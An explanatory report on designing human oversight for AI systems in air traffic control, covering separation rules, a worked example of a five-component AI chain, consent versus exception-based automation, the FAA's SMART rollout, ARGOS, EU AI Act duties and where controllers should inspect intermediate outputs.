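# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Keep Aircraft Separated: Where to Inspect, What to Make Correctable, and How Much a Reviewer Can Check

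## How aircraft are kept apart and what AI does in that work today

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them through the sky in an orderly flow. Controllers do most of this by voice. Each is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, and tells the pilots in it by radio what level, heading or speed to fly. Research groups now build AI systems that transcribe radio speech, predict flight paths, detect aircraft that will come too close together, and propose instructions to separate them. Human oversight of such a system means that a person can see and change its output before it affects an aircraft. How far this is possible depends on the controller's ordinary work, especially how few minutes it leaves for checking.

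### Separation minima

The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. The horizontal minimum is commonly 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) en route and 3 nautical miles nearer to airports. The vertical minimum is usually 1,000 feet. Aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums, so one airliner may cross directly above another with 1,000 feet between them, or the two may fly at the same height 5 nautical miles apart.

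The minimum distances vary. Aircraft far from the radar antenna, or in an area of poor coverage, may need to be 10 miles apart. Above 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum rises to 2,000 feet. On final approach, an aircraft must also stay clear of wake turbulence, the disturbed air trailing from the wings of the aircraft ahead, so the gap depends on the size of both. In the least regulated class of airspace, controllers do not have to separate aircraft. Airliners nearly always fly under instrument flight rules, and in controlled airspace controllers separate all such flights from one another.

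A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. Other writers sometimes use "conflict" for the breach itself, or for two flight plans that require the same runway or route at the same time.

Good controlling requires more than maintaining the minimum separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, teaches new controllers that an instruction should leave the aircraft safely apart even if they issue no other after it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the controller resolves a conflict by climbing an aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. A proposed clearance can therefore respect the 5-mile minimum and still be poor controlling if it relies on someone remembering to issue a second one.

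### The controller's cycle

In an invented example, Coastline 318 is flying level at flight level 350 (roughly 35,000 feet). Northair 52 is climbing through flight level 290 at 1,200 feet a minute, and the controller has cleared it to flight level 370. Their tracks cross at right angles. Both aircraft cover 8 nautical miles a minute, and they are 40 and 44 miles from the crossing point.

The controller watches the traffic on a radar display and on flight strips, which are paper or electronic records of each flight's details and the instructions given so far. From these the controller predicts where the two aircraft will be. In about five and a quarter minutes they will pass 2.8 miles apart, with some 300 feet between them vertically. Both distances are below the minimum, so this is a conflict. Detecting it is the third step of the cycle.

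The controller then chooses a solution. They could turn either aircraft, or stop Northair 52's climb at flight level 340 and keep it 1,000 feet below Coastline 318 for as long as necessary. Their options are limited by agreements with neighbouring sectors on the point and level at which each flight will cross the boundary. If the next sector expects Northair 52 at flight level 370, keeping it at 340 may require a call to renegotiate.

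The controller then speaks the clearance, which is an authorisation or instruction to a pilot, such as a level, heading or speed. The pilot repeats it in what is called the readback. The controller has to listen to the readback because a pilot who answers "three six zero" has misunderstood the clearance. Last, the controller monitors compliance by watching the aircraft level off.

Northair 52 will pass flight level 340 four minutes and ten seconds after this example starts. Before then, the controller must finish every step up to and including the readback, and leave the crew enough time to act, while also attending to the other aircraft in the sector. Any check of an AI system's output has to fit into the same four minutes.

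### The last two defences

If the cycle fails, two devices remain. One is the short-term conflict alert, a ground system that uses radar and other surveillance data, sometimes with flight-plan data, to project each aircraft's path and warn the controller of an imminent or actual loss of separation. It typically looks only about two minutes ahead, because predictions grow less certain with time and a longer window would cause more nuisance alerts, which are warnings about aircraft that would have passed safely. It normally doesn't suggest a remedy.

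In the example, the alarm would sound after roughly three minutes, as Northair 52 climbs through about flight level 325. The controller would then have about 75 seconds to stop the climb at flight level 340.

The second device is the collision avoidance system on board the aircraft, of which TCAS is the standard type. It detects other aircraft without help from the ground and gives the pilots instructions to climb or descend. A controller who reacts to the ground alarm will usually order a turn, because a turn cannot contradict a TCAS instruction to climb or descend that the pilots may be receiving at the same moment.

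Both devices act too late to serve as a check on a proposed clearance. They protect against a collision after planning has gone wrong, whether a person or a machine did the planning.

### An example chain of five learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The illustrative chain below has five of them. Its last column follows the two invented flights from when the controller cleared Northair 52 to climb.

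| Component | Takes in | Passes on | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Radio audio | A transcript | "Northair five two, climb flight level three seven zero" |
| Text to structured clearance | The transcript | A record of callsign, type of instruction and value | Northair 52, climb, 370 |
| Path prediction | The record, surveillance positions, flight plans | An expected path for each aircraft | Northair 52 passes level 350 after five minutes and levels off at 370 |
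| Conflict detection | The expected paths | A list of conflicts | Northair 52 and Coastline 318, 2.8 miles and 300 feet apart |
| Resolution proposal | The list and the paths | One or more suggested clearances | Stop Northair 52's climb at 340 |

An intermediate output is a result that one component passes to the next. An inspection point is a place in the chain where such an output is shown to a person who can act on it. A correction is a change that person makes to the output, provided the later components then use the changed version. The resolution proposal is the clearance suggested at the end of the chain.

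A mistake in one component can pass through all the later ones. Suppose the first component had written "three four zero" for "three seven zero". The predicted path would level off 1,000 feet below Coastline 318, the list of conflicts would be empty, and no proposal would appear, even though the four later components had worked as designed. A controller who saw only the resolution proposals would have nothing to review while the real aircraft kept climbing towards flight level 370.

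No deployed system is known to contain all five components. The best evidence comes from Carvell and colleagues, who write that the tools now in operation find potential conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve the conflicts. If that is right, nothing in service has the fifth component. Control rooms do have counterparts to the third and fourth, but these need not be learned from data, because geometry and written rules can do both jobs.

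### What "end-to-end" means

In this report, an end-to-end system is any system that covers the whole path from raw radio and surveillance inputs to a proposed or issued clearance. This includes both the five-part chain and a single network that maps audio and radar positions directly to a clearance. Machine-learning engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a single network trained as one piece.

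The chain is easier to oversee because it produces the transcript, the predicted path and the list of conflicts separately, and engineers can display any of them. A single network has no such intermediate outputs, so a controller who receives "stop climb at 340" from it has to work out unaided which aircraft the instruction is meant to avoid and whether the system was using the right cleared level.

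A single network still has advantages. If the recogniser finds "four" and "seven" almost equally likely, a plain transcript records only the likelier word and loses the uncertainty. A network without a transcript step can keep both possibilities until it can use the predicted paths to choose between them. Training can also optimise the whole network for good clearances, which are the result that matters, rather than for good transcripts.

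Engineers could train a single network to print a transcript and a list of conflicts beside its clearance for the controller to read. But nothing in this design guarantees that the clearance depends on them, so correcting the transcript might not change the clearance. In a chain of separate components, the path predictor takes the corrected transcript as its input, provided the engineers have built it to run again after a change.

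The reviewer is the person who does this checking during operation, usually the controller responsible for the sector, who is also talking to pilots. Overload means having more work in a given period than a person can do properly. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, typically when the system is usually right and other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself, including when the recommendation is wrong.

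### What is in operation in late 2026

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, wrote that no existing system automates the controller's decision-making. They described control as still manual after more than five decades of research, which began with rule-based programs and later turned to deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in simulation. They considered ARGOS the closest to such a system. It is a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on heuristics and is not yet in operation.

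The paper attributes the slow progress to academic researchers simplifying the problem to suit the technique they want to try, so that the result no longer resembles what controllers do. Its writers have a stake in this explanation, since they go on to offer a more realistic test through Project Bluebird, a British research partnership. The paper's statement about deployed systems comes from its introduction and does not rest on a survey of the world's control centres, but it was written by people inside a large control provider, who would be well placed to know of a counterexample.

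The AI software that has drawn the most attention in the United States does a different job, which is to reduce congestion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, launched the software, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), at three airports around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), SMART adjusts schedules based on all planned airline flights, weather, wind and other variables. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, had earlier sold similar software to airline dispatchers.

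SMART's users are traffic managers, who balance demand against capacity across whole regions. They do not talk to pilots or separate aircraft. In a fact sheet from before the launch, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, FAA calls the tool a planning layer and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. FAA also says the tool will identify "potential conflicts", but it uses the term for more than predicted breaches of the separation minimum. It describes operational clashes that now surface when flights are at the gate, taxiing or already airborne. In an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said that "the machine never makes a decision."

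In a statement WWNO carried at the launch of SMART, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce because it had taken no part in the design, testing or implementation. Dave Riley, a former controller, told WWNO he did not fear the software because people would still separate the aircraft. He doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers, which forces many into overtime.

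Members of Congress objected more sharply, writing in an October 9 letter that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They added that, according to several sources, frontline safety workers had learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. Days later, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk management (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They worried, among other things, that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

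The FAA went ahead and expanded SMART on November 10 to all 22 of the country's en route centres, the facilities that control traffic between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). In its first results, released the same day, the agency said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September, or fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (AVweb, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). These figures measure only efficiency and do not show how often traffic managers rejected a recommendation, or how often they should have.

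Three days after the expansion, a ground stop halted departures across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, traced the failure to a contractor's botched router installation, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford on November 24 that the FAA had expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. They asked what performance data justified the expansion and how the agency measured the reliability and use of the tool's recommendations. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* describes Bedford's answers at a House hearing on December 1. He said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on more routes. He also said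 the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres.

Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, said in his prepared remarks that if SMART really left controllers' procedures alone, the aviation unions should be saying so too, but he was hearing the opposite.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Software that is separate from controllers' systems can still change their work, because a new route or departure time changes which aircraft arrive in a sector and when. The government expects such an effect. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised at the launch that SMART would reduce stress on controllers. Measurements could show whether it reduces controllers' workload or just moves it to another sector. When a committee member pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand, he named none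 and pointed to an embedded safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems.

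## Deciding what the person is responsible for

The maker of SMART can say that its software never decides anything because a traffic manager decides whether to act on each recommendation. Designers of a process that ends in a clearance must be more specific about which decisions the controller makes, which ones the software makes, and what the controller can do when a software decision looks wrong. A controller who has to approve every clearance needs to see each one early enough to judge it, while one who handles only the difficult flights mainly needs to know when an easy flight has become difficult.

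### Four stages of automation

Human-factors researchers often divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used this division in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may do nearly all of the analysis and none of the deciding.

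| Stage | Part of the example chain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Speech to text, text to structured clearance | Northair 52 has clearance to climb to 370 |
| Analysing it | Path prediction, conflict detection | It will pass 2.8 miles and 300 feet from Coastline 318 |
| Deciding | Resolution proposal | Stop the climb at 340 |
| Acting | None | Someone tells the pilot |

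The fit is inexact. Turning a transcript into a structured clearance takes some interpretation, so it could also count as analysis. The chain also stops before acting, so a person or other software still has to transmit the clearance by voice or by data link, which carries text messages between the ground and the cockpit.

At the deciding stage, software can narrow the options, recommend one, carry it out if the person agrees, or carry it out and report afterwards. Eurocontrol's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany, already has a tool that narrows the options. When a controller there opens the menu for entering a clearance, the software marks any level or heading that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, according to *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route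 Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022). The controller still chooses from the remaining options.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accepted a lot of automation in the two information stages, provided it was reliable, but were more cautious about automating decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. This suggests having the machine find conflicts and the person solve them, although handing over the search can affect how well the person solves them. De Rooij and colleagues cite research in which controllers who left only detection to software understood the traffic less well and more often chose inferior solutions. Searching for conflicts seems to be part of how a controller learns the traffic situation that a solution has to fit.

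### Approval before action and action unless stopped

When software proposes clearances, designers have to choose what happens if the controller does not respond. The system can wait for a person to accept a clearance before issuing it, which aviation researchers often call "management by consent", or it can issue the clearance unless a person intervenes in time, which they often call "management by exception".

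Suppose the chain proposes stopping Northair 52's climb at flight level 340 as soon as the conflict arises, while the controller is busy with a pilot elsewhere in the sector. Under approval before action, Northair 52 keeps climbing until the short-term conflict alert sounds, which leaves little more than a minute to stop the climb. Under action unless stopped, with a one-minute window, the system sends the clearance as the aircraft passes flight level 302, which resolves the conflict before the controller has looked at it.

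Suppose the proposal is wrong because the speech recogniser mistranscribed an earlier clearance. A third aircraft is flying level at 340 near the crossing point, but the chain predicts that it will descend. Under approval before action, the original conflict remains if the controller does nothing. Under action unless stopped, the system levels Northair 52 off at the third aircraft's height if the controller does nothing. The chain will not detect the error until surveillance shows that the third aircraft has failed to descend.

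In an invented example, the controller fails to answer 50 of every 1,000 proposals in time, and 2 per cent of proposals are wrong. If the system needs approval before acting, 50 conflicts are left for the controller to notice later or for the alarm to catch. If it acts unless stopped, it resolves 49 of them and issues one bad clearance.

That seems worthwhile only if the number of unanswered proposals stays at 50. The number could rise, because controllers have less reason to look when doing nothing usually produces the right result. With 600 unanswered proposals, the same error rate would produce 12 bad clearances.

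Approval before action takes the controller a few seconds on every proposal, including the great majority that are right. Action unless stopped saves time only on proposals that nobody checks. Properly checking a proposal takes just as long under either arrangement, and under action unless stopped the controller has to finish before a deadline that the software sets.

The two arrangements also leave different records. An approval shows at least that someone pressed a key. When a window runs out, the log doesn't show whether the controller agreed or never looked, which matters to anyone who later uses the log to judge the proposals.

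A controller who intervenes after the crew has received a clearance can no longer just reject it. Cancelling it takes a new clearance and a new readback, and by then the aircraft may have begun to turn or level off.

In the concept paper *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues insist that the controller must be able to accept, reject or modify a suggestion. They give the example of a reroute around turbulence, where the controller may have newer information than the software. They also worry about automation complacency, which can affect approval before action too, because people can accept proposals out of habit. De Rooij and colleagues, however, point to research showing that controllers are reluctant to accept decision aids. If so, approval before action gives them more to read and little help.

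A system can use both arrangements. When a flight that the computer directs conflicts with one that the controller directs, de Rooij and colleagues would allow either arrangement if the proposal moves only the computer's flight. If it also moves the controller's flight, they want explicit consent.

### Dividing the traffic by flight

So far the person and the software have worked on the same aircraft, each doing a different part of the job. The alternative is to assign each flight entirely to one or the other.

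*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), based on doctoral research at TU Delft, compares two strategies for introducing automation. A function-based strategy gradually raises the level of automation for all flights, while a constraint-based strategy highly automates some flights and leaves the rest to the controller. De Rooij argues that decades of experiments have linked the function-based strategy to poor awareness of the traffic, sudden peaks in workload, fading skills and boredom. The constraint-based strategy keeps controllers practising on real traffic and makes it clear at any moment who is directing each aircraft.

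There is a precedent among human controllers. CORDIS's *Separation Management and Controller Tools* describes European trials of flight-centric control, in which each controller is responsible for a certain number of aircraft across a wide area instead of all the aircraft in one sector.

The hard part is choosing which flights the computer should handle. In the 1990s researchers proposed setting aside flights that needed no action, but this relieved controllers very little because they already gave those flights little attention. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the computer must also take flights that need some active control. They would start with "basic" flights, which require little monitoring or thought.

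De Rooij tested ways of dividing flights between the controller and the computer, using professional controllers from Maastricht. In the first simulation, they could delegate any flight and mostly ignored the suggestions on screen. Most rejected a geographical split, in which the computer would run one sector and the controller another. They preferred a division based on how flights interact.

He then showed controllers snapshots of real traffic with one flight added and asked how complex that flight was. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the most and least complex flights, and the ratings depended mostly on possible interactions with other aircraft. This suggests that designers could use one set of rules for a whole control room.

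In the last and most realistic experiment, controllers preferred an allocation based on interactions to a simpler one based on traffic flows. The gain in efficiency was small. These results suggest that controllers can work alongside such a system and have sensible views about which flights it should be given. But preferences and efficiency figures cannot show whether controllers would notice if the computer mishandled one of its flights.

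A "basic" flight can become complicated when a thunderstorm blocks its route or another pilot requests its flight level. The allocation therefore needs a rule for returning flights to the controller, who needs enough warning to learn what the flight has been doing.

### When one aircraft of each kind conflicts

Dividing responsibility by flight works best when the computer's flights and the controller's flights stay apart. De Rooij and colleagues call a conflict mixed when the computer directs one aircraft and the controller directs the other. The computer would avoid steering its flights into mixed conflicts, but the researchers accept that some will occur.

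Suppose the computer has Northair 52 and the controller has Coastline 318. The task analysis sets out three ways to proceed:

- The controller solves the conflict alone, or hands Coastline 318 to the computer so that it directs both aircraft.
- The computer proposes a solution, under approval before action or action unless stopped.
- The computer moves Northair 52 out of the way without asking.

Each option has a drawback. Handing over Coastline 318 is quick, but the computer may issue both flights more clearances than the conflict requires. A proposal takes time to understand. If the computer moves only its own aircraft, the controller has less work, but the solution may be inefficient because the best one might have been a small change to Coastline 318. The solution could also interfere with the controller's plan for the sector.

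The deeper problem is that controllers look less often at flights they are not directing, as experiments on passive monitoring have also found. The computer may have changed Northair 52's route or level since the controller last thought about it. The conflict then comes as a surprise, and the controller has to work out what the delegated aircraft is doing before choosing a clearance for the other one. The controller has to do the same before giving any clearance for unrelated reasons, since it might put a manual flight in the way of a delegated one.

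At Maastricht, two controllers work each sector side by side. One talks to the pilots while the other coordinates with neighbouring sectors and can add a pair of aircraft that might conflict to a list on the first controller's screen. When the coordinating controller sends a clearance by data link, the changed item lights up briefly in magenta. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the computer could do the same, listing mixed conflicts early and highlighting its own clearances. However, the computer cannot explain its actions in conversation as a colleague can, and more elaborate displays of its planned actions would give the controller more to take in.

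The evidence for this account of controllers' work is thin. The researchers based the account on the literature, on watching two controllers for two hours each, and on an earlier simulation involving six. When de Rooij later tried to measure the steps in an experiment, he found it difficult because experts take shortcuts and do several things at once. In his last experiment, he found that the computer should be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and work to the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, so that fewer mixed conflicts arise.

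### ARGOS and its current status

Maastricht has chosen to divide its traffic this way in ARGOS, Eurocontrol's prototype. Peter Hendrickx, who leads development at the centre, argues in a slide presentation that a centre that gradually automates more functions for all traffic must pass through a stage in which software makes most of the decisions and people merely monitor it (Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*). Maastricht wants to skip that stage by fully automating simple situations and then widening the range of situations it automates. For complex situations, ARGOS would support the controller's decisions and help carry them out.

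Under the requirements in the slides, ARGOS would have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The margin presumably grows because predictions become less certain. A pair expected to pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes would meet the separation minimum but fail the requirement. ARGOS should also send its flights directly to their exit points, keep them inside the sector and produce stable solutions, so that its plan does not change every few seconds.

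Its learned components mainly predict flight paths. The slides describe models that estimate speeds and climb rates from aircraft type, operator, temperature and other data. The prototype relies on heuristics, so the part that chooses clearances appears to follow written rules. Written rules make it easier to state in advance how the system should behave, although a rule can still produce a bad clearance from a bad prediction.

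ARGOS would send its clearances by data link, so it needs a substitute for listening to the readback. After sending a new level, the ground system would check the level the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits automatically. After a route change, it would check the path that the aircraft's flight computer reports. These checks confirm that the crew received and entered the clearance, but not that the clearance was a good one.

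The project's progress is harder to establish. The prototype had reached version 2.19 when Hendrickx presented it. Eurocontrol's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* calls the system a "vision" and gives night traffic as an example of when it might act autonomously. Undated slides by Santurbano list it as under development, and de Rooij described it the same way in May 2025.

ARGOS remains a well-specified proposal, because neither the factsheet nor the two slide decks give trial results, such as how often controllers disagreed with its solutions or had to take a flight back. Across aviation, *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, July 2026) reported that no AI system with even a medium level of automation was active in operations.

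The long-term European plan nevertheless has the same aim. Slides Nunez presented at an aviation workshop describe a vision for 2045 in which software issues routine clearances and controllers keep the tasks where people add something.

### Oversight away from the radar screen

Under any of these arrangements, the controller has minutes at most to notice a mistake, while other people can look for patterns over weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that includes both groups. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. The framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which an appendix applies to air traffic control.

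| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Predictions, alerts and proposals, compared with radar and flight strips | A single output, or whether a function stays switched on |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Logs, error patterns, incident reports | The software, its training data, procedures |
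| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audit reports and evidence from the other layers | Whether the organisation must correct or suspend a system |

The layers describe roles, and one person may have several. A controller who uses a proposed clearance is doing the task, but is also overseeing the system when deciding whether to trust the proposal. This is realistic, but the controller has to divide their time between controlling and oversight. The appendix lists heavy workload as a reason why real-time oversight might fail, along with unclear division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor.

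It gives the controller six options. The controller could accept the proposal to stop Northair 52 at flight level 340, override it by turning the aircraft instead, or modify it by choosing flight level 330. The controller could also verify something first, for instance by asking the pilot which level the crew has selected. If the proposals keep going wrong, the controller could disable the function and return to manual procedures, or escalate the problem to technical support.

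These options take very different amounts of time. Accepting takes a moment. Verifying uses part of the four minutes before Northair 52 passes flight level 340, and escalating will probably help only later flights. Disabling the function stops further bad proposals, but someone must still solve the present conflict by hand. Even if a design offers all six options, the person may have time only to accept or override in a busy sector.

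For the systemic layer, Gaube and colleagues want the system to log its intermediate steps and its final output. For a path prediction, this means recording the aircraft performance figures, wind estimates and waypoint calculations used. An investigator who knows only that the predicted path was wrong cannot tell whether the cause was a poor wind estimate or a misheard clearance. The log should be impossible to alter, and engineers should be able to replay an incident from it. Developers would also study which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected, and might use that data to retrain the models. If the system acts unless a controller stops it, developers would have to avoid treating every case where the time to object ran out as agreement.

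The framework's appendix is a worked example, not a report of a control-room trial. It lists conflict resolution among the AI functions that assist controllers, which goes beyond the tools Carvell and colleagues found in operation. It also states that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. That may be fair for today's tools, but it is weak evidence about a computer that directs a third of the flights in a sector.

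Gaube and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper. They warn that poor designs give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The organisation can then say that a human is in charge, and after an accident that person may take the blame for a failure the designers caused. They write that overseers need relevant information that they can notice and interpret, and the authority, skill and time to intervene.

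In the concept for shared airspace at Maastricht that de Rooij and colleagues analyse, the controller remains ultimately responsible for every flight in the area, including those the computer directs, and can take back any of them at any moment. But the purpose of delegating a flight is to let the controller stop attending to it. The button that returns a flight therefore gives the controller only formal control unless something prompts them to press it while there is still time.

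One option is to move some of the responsibility away from the controller. According to Hendrickx, in the legal analysis for ARGOS, liability is expected to shift from individual operators to organisations and producers, and from negligence to defectiveness. An inquiry would then focus less on whether the controller was careless and more on whether the system was fit for use. However, this is the project's own expectation, and courts don't have to agree with it.

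### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

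That last requirement is hard to meet in air traffic control because, as Gaube and colleagues write, aircraft "cannot be parked or paused". Halting the software leaves a controller in charge of all its flights, which they may not have been following. A safe state must therefore include enough staff, and few enough aircraft, for people to take over.

Article 14 affects aviation indirectly. Stroeve and colleagues explain that the Act amends the articles on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft in the EU's civil aviation law so that they refer to the requirements for high-risk AI. Aviation rule-makers must take those requirements into account, and control centres must follow the resulting rules.

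Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither date is by itself a deadline for a control centre, because the centre's duties depend on when the aviation rules change.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares those rules. Its guidance classifies AI by what the person still has to do. Level 1 AI assists a human. Level 2 AI works with a human as a team, and may decide and act under human direction or supervision. Level 3 AI is advanced automation that operates with little or no human supervision.

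On this scale, a system that proposes a resolution and waits for approval seems to belong in Level 1, and one that acts unless stopped seems to belong in Level 2. Fully automated handling of basic flights could fall into Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how closely the controller still has to supervise them. Pham and colleagues note that the first objectives EASA published for approving AI covered Level 1. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), which create no duties until the agency adopts them.

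The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for showing that AI in aviation is safe, but does not prescribe how a controller should oversee it. One principle is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, partly because doing so blurs who is responsible. With SMART, the FAA leaves controllers responsible for separation. That can work for software that plans routes and departure times, but the designers of a system that proposes clearances would still not know how much checking they may expect from the controller.

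## Choosing where in the chain a person should look

The example chain produces five results, from the transcript to the resolution proposal. Each is handed over to the next component or, at the end of the chain, to the controller. A controller who had to approve all five for every flight would have little time left for the traffic, but one who saw only the proposals would miss any error that stops a proposal from appearing. The designer therefore has to choose at which hand-overs the controller should check the result.

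### Four questions for each hand-over

A designer can take the hand-overs one at a time and ask:

1. Can a person judge this output faster than they could produce it?
2. Do they hold evidence that the component lacks?
3. Is there time to act?
4. How much harm follows if an error passes?

The answers sort each kind of output into one of three groups. Under live review, the controller checks every output as it appears. Under review on exception, the software shows an output only if it meets a set condition, such as low confidence in a transcript. The rest go into a log for later audit, which the framework of Gaube and colleagues calls for anyway. This sorting determines only what the controller sees, and whether the system then waits for approval or acts unless stopped is a separate decision.

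Speed matters because a check that takes as long as the original job saves no time. A list of predicted conflicts is quick to check for false alarms but slow to check for omissions. If the list pairs Northair 52 with Coastline 318, the controller can look at the two aircraft and decide within seconds whether the conflict is real. To confirm that the list is complete, the controller has to search the whole sector, where 15 aircraft form 105 possible pairs. Experienced controllers dismiss most of those at a glance, but they would still be doing the work the software was supposed to take over.

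A reviewer with the same information as the component can only repeat its work. The controller who spoke a clearance knows what they meant to say, which is information no speech recogniser has. They may also have just agreed a lower level by phone with a neighbouring sector. For a predicted climb, the software usually has better information than the reviewer because it can use wind forecasts and records of earlier flights.

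If the controller cannot act on the output in time to change the outcome, the designer needs an automatic check or an inspection point earlier in the chain.

The harm depends more on which errors get through than on how many. A speech recogniser that mishears "good morning" endangers no one, but one wrong digit in a flight level can hide a conflict. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *AIRHILT* that word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, does not capture how a mistake combines with the positions of the aircraft and the state of the person listening.

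The questions might give the answers below for the example chain. These answers are a designer's judgements and do not come from a trial with controllers.

| Output | Faster to judge than to produce? | What the controller can add | Time to act | Harm if wrong | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes, for someone who heard the call | What the speaker meant | Usually minutes | Slight for most words, serious for a callsign or number | Log |
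| Structured clearance | Yes, at a glance | Which clearance they gave | Usually minutes | Serious, because all later outputs depend on it | Live review |
| Expected path | No | Little, apart from pilots' requests | Usually minutes | Serious if other aircraft are near | Review on exception |
| List of conflicts | Yes for a listed pair, no for a missing one | Plans not yet in the system | Depends on how early the software detects the conflict | Serious if a conflict is missing | Live review of listed pairs, review on exception for pairs just outside the limit |
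| Resolution proposal | Yes, if the display includes the affected aircraft | Weather, requests, agreements with other sectors | Least | Serious and direct | Live review |

The transcript goes to the log because the structured clearance repeats the parts that matter. If the speech recogniser writes "three four zero" for "three seven zero", the clearance will show 340, and the controller can catch the mistake there without reading the whole sentence.

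For the expected path, the software could compare each aircraft's actual climb with the climb it predicted a minute earlier and alert the controller when they differ by more than a set amount. The controller would then look at a few unusual flights instead of judging every prediction. Three kinds of live review remain, and whether one person can handle all three depends on the total load in the sector.

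### How errors accumulate

Even accurate components produce a noticeable number of errors when several work in a row. Suppose the first four components of the chain are each right 98 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and no component repairs an earlier mistake. The share of items that comes through all four without an error is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

About 78 in every 1,000 items therefore contain at least one error when they reach the fifth component. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative and was not measured on any system.

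The same assumptions give a rough idea of where a check helps most. Suppose the controller catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors at one inspection point. A check after the structured clearance cuts the first two components' errors from about 40 per 1,000 items to 8, but the next two components then add their own, leaving about 47 items per 1,000 wrong. Checking after the list of conflicts instead leaves only about 16 per 1,000 wrong.

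The later check is clearly better on this arithmetic, but it loses its advantage if the controller catches fewer than about 40 per cent of the errors at that point. That could easily happen, because the controller has nothing on the screen to question when a conflict is missing from the list.

Errors in a real chain are not independent, partly because several components can fail for the same reason. Radio noise can spoil both the controller's clearance and the pilot's readback, so comparing the two transcripts may not reveal the mistake. Gaube and colleagues give an example from hiring, where software transcribes recorded job interviews and then scores the applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, so the errors fall repeatedly on the same people and can lower their scores.

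The share of wrong items would be 2 per cent if all four components made their mistakes on the same items, and 8 per cent if no two of them made mistakes on the same item. Assuming independence gives a total near the upper limit, but it also suggests that errors are spread evenly, which can lead a designer to put the checks in the wrong place.

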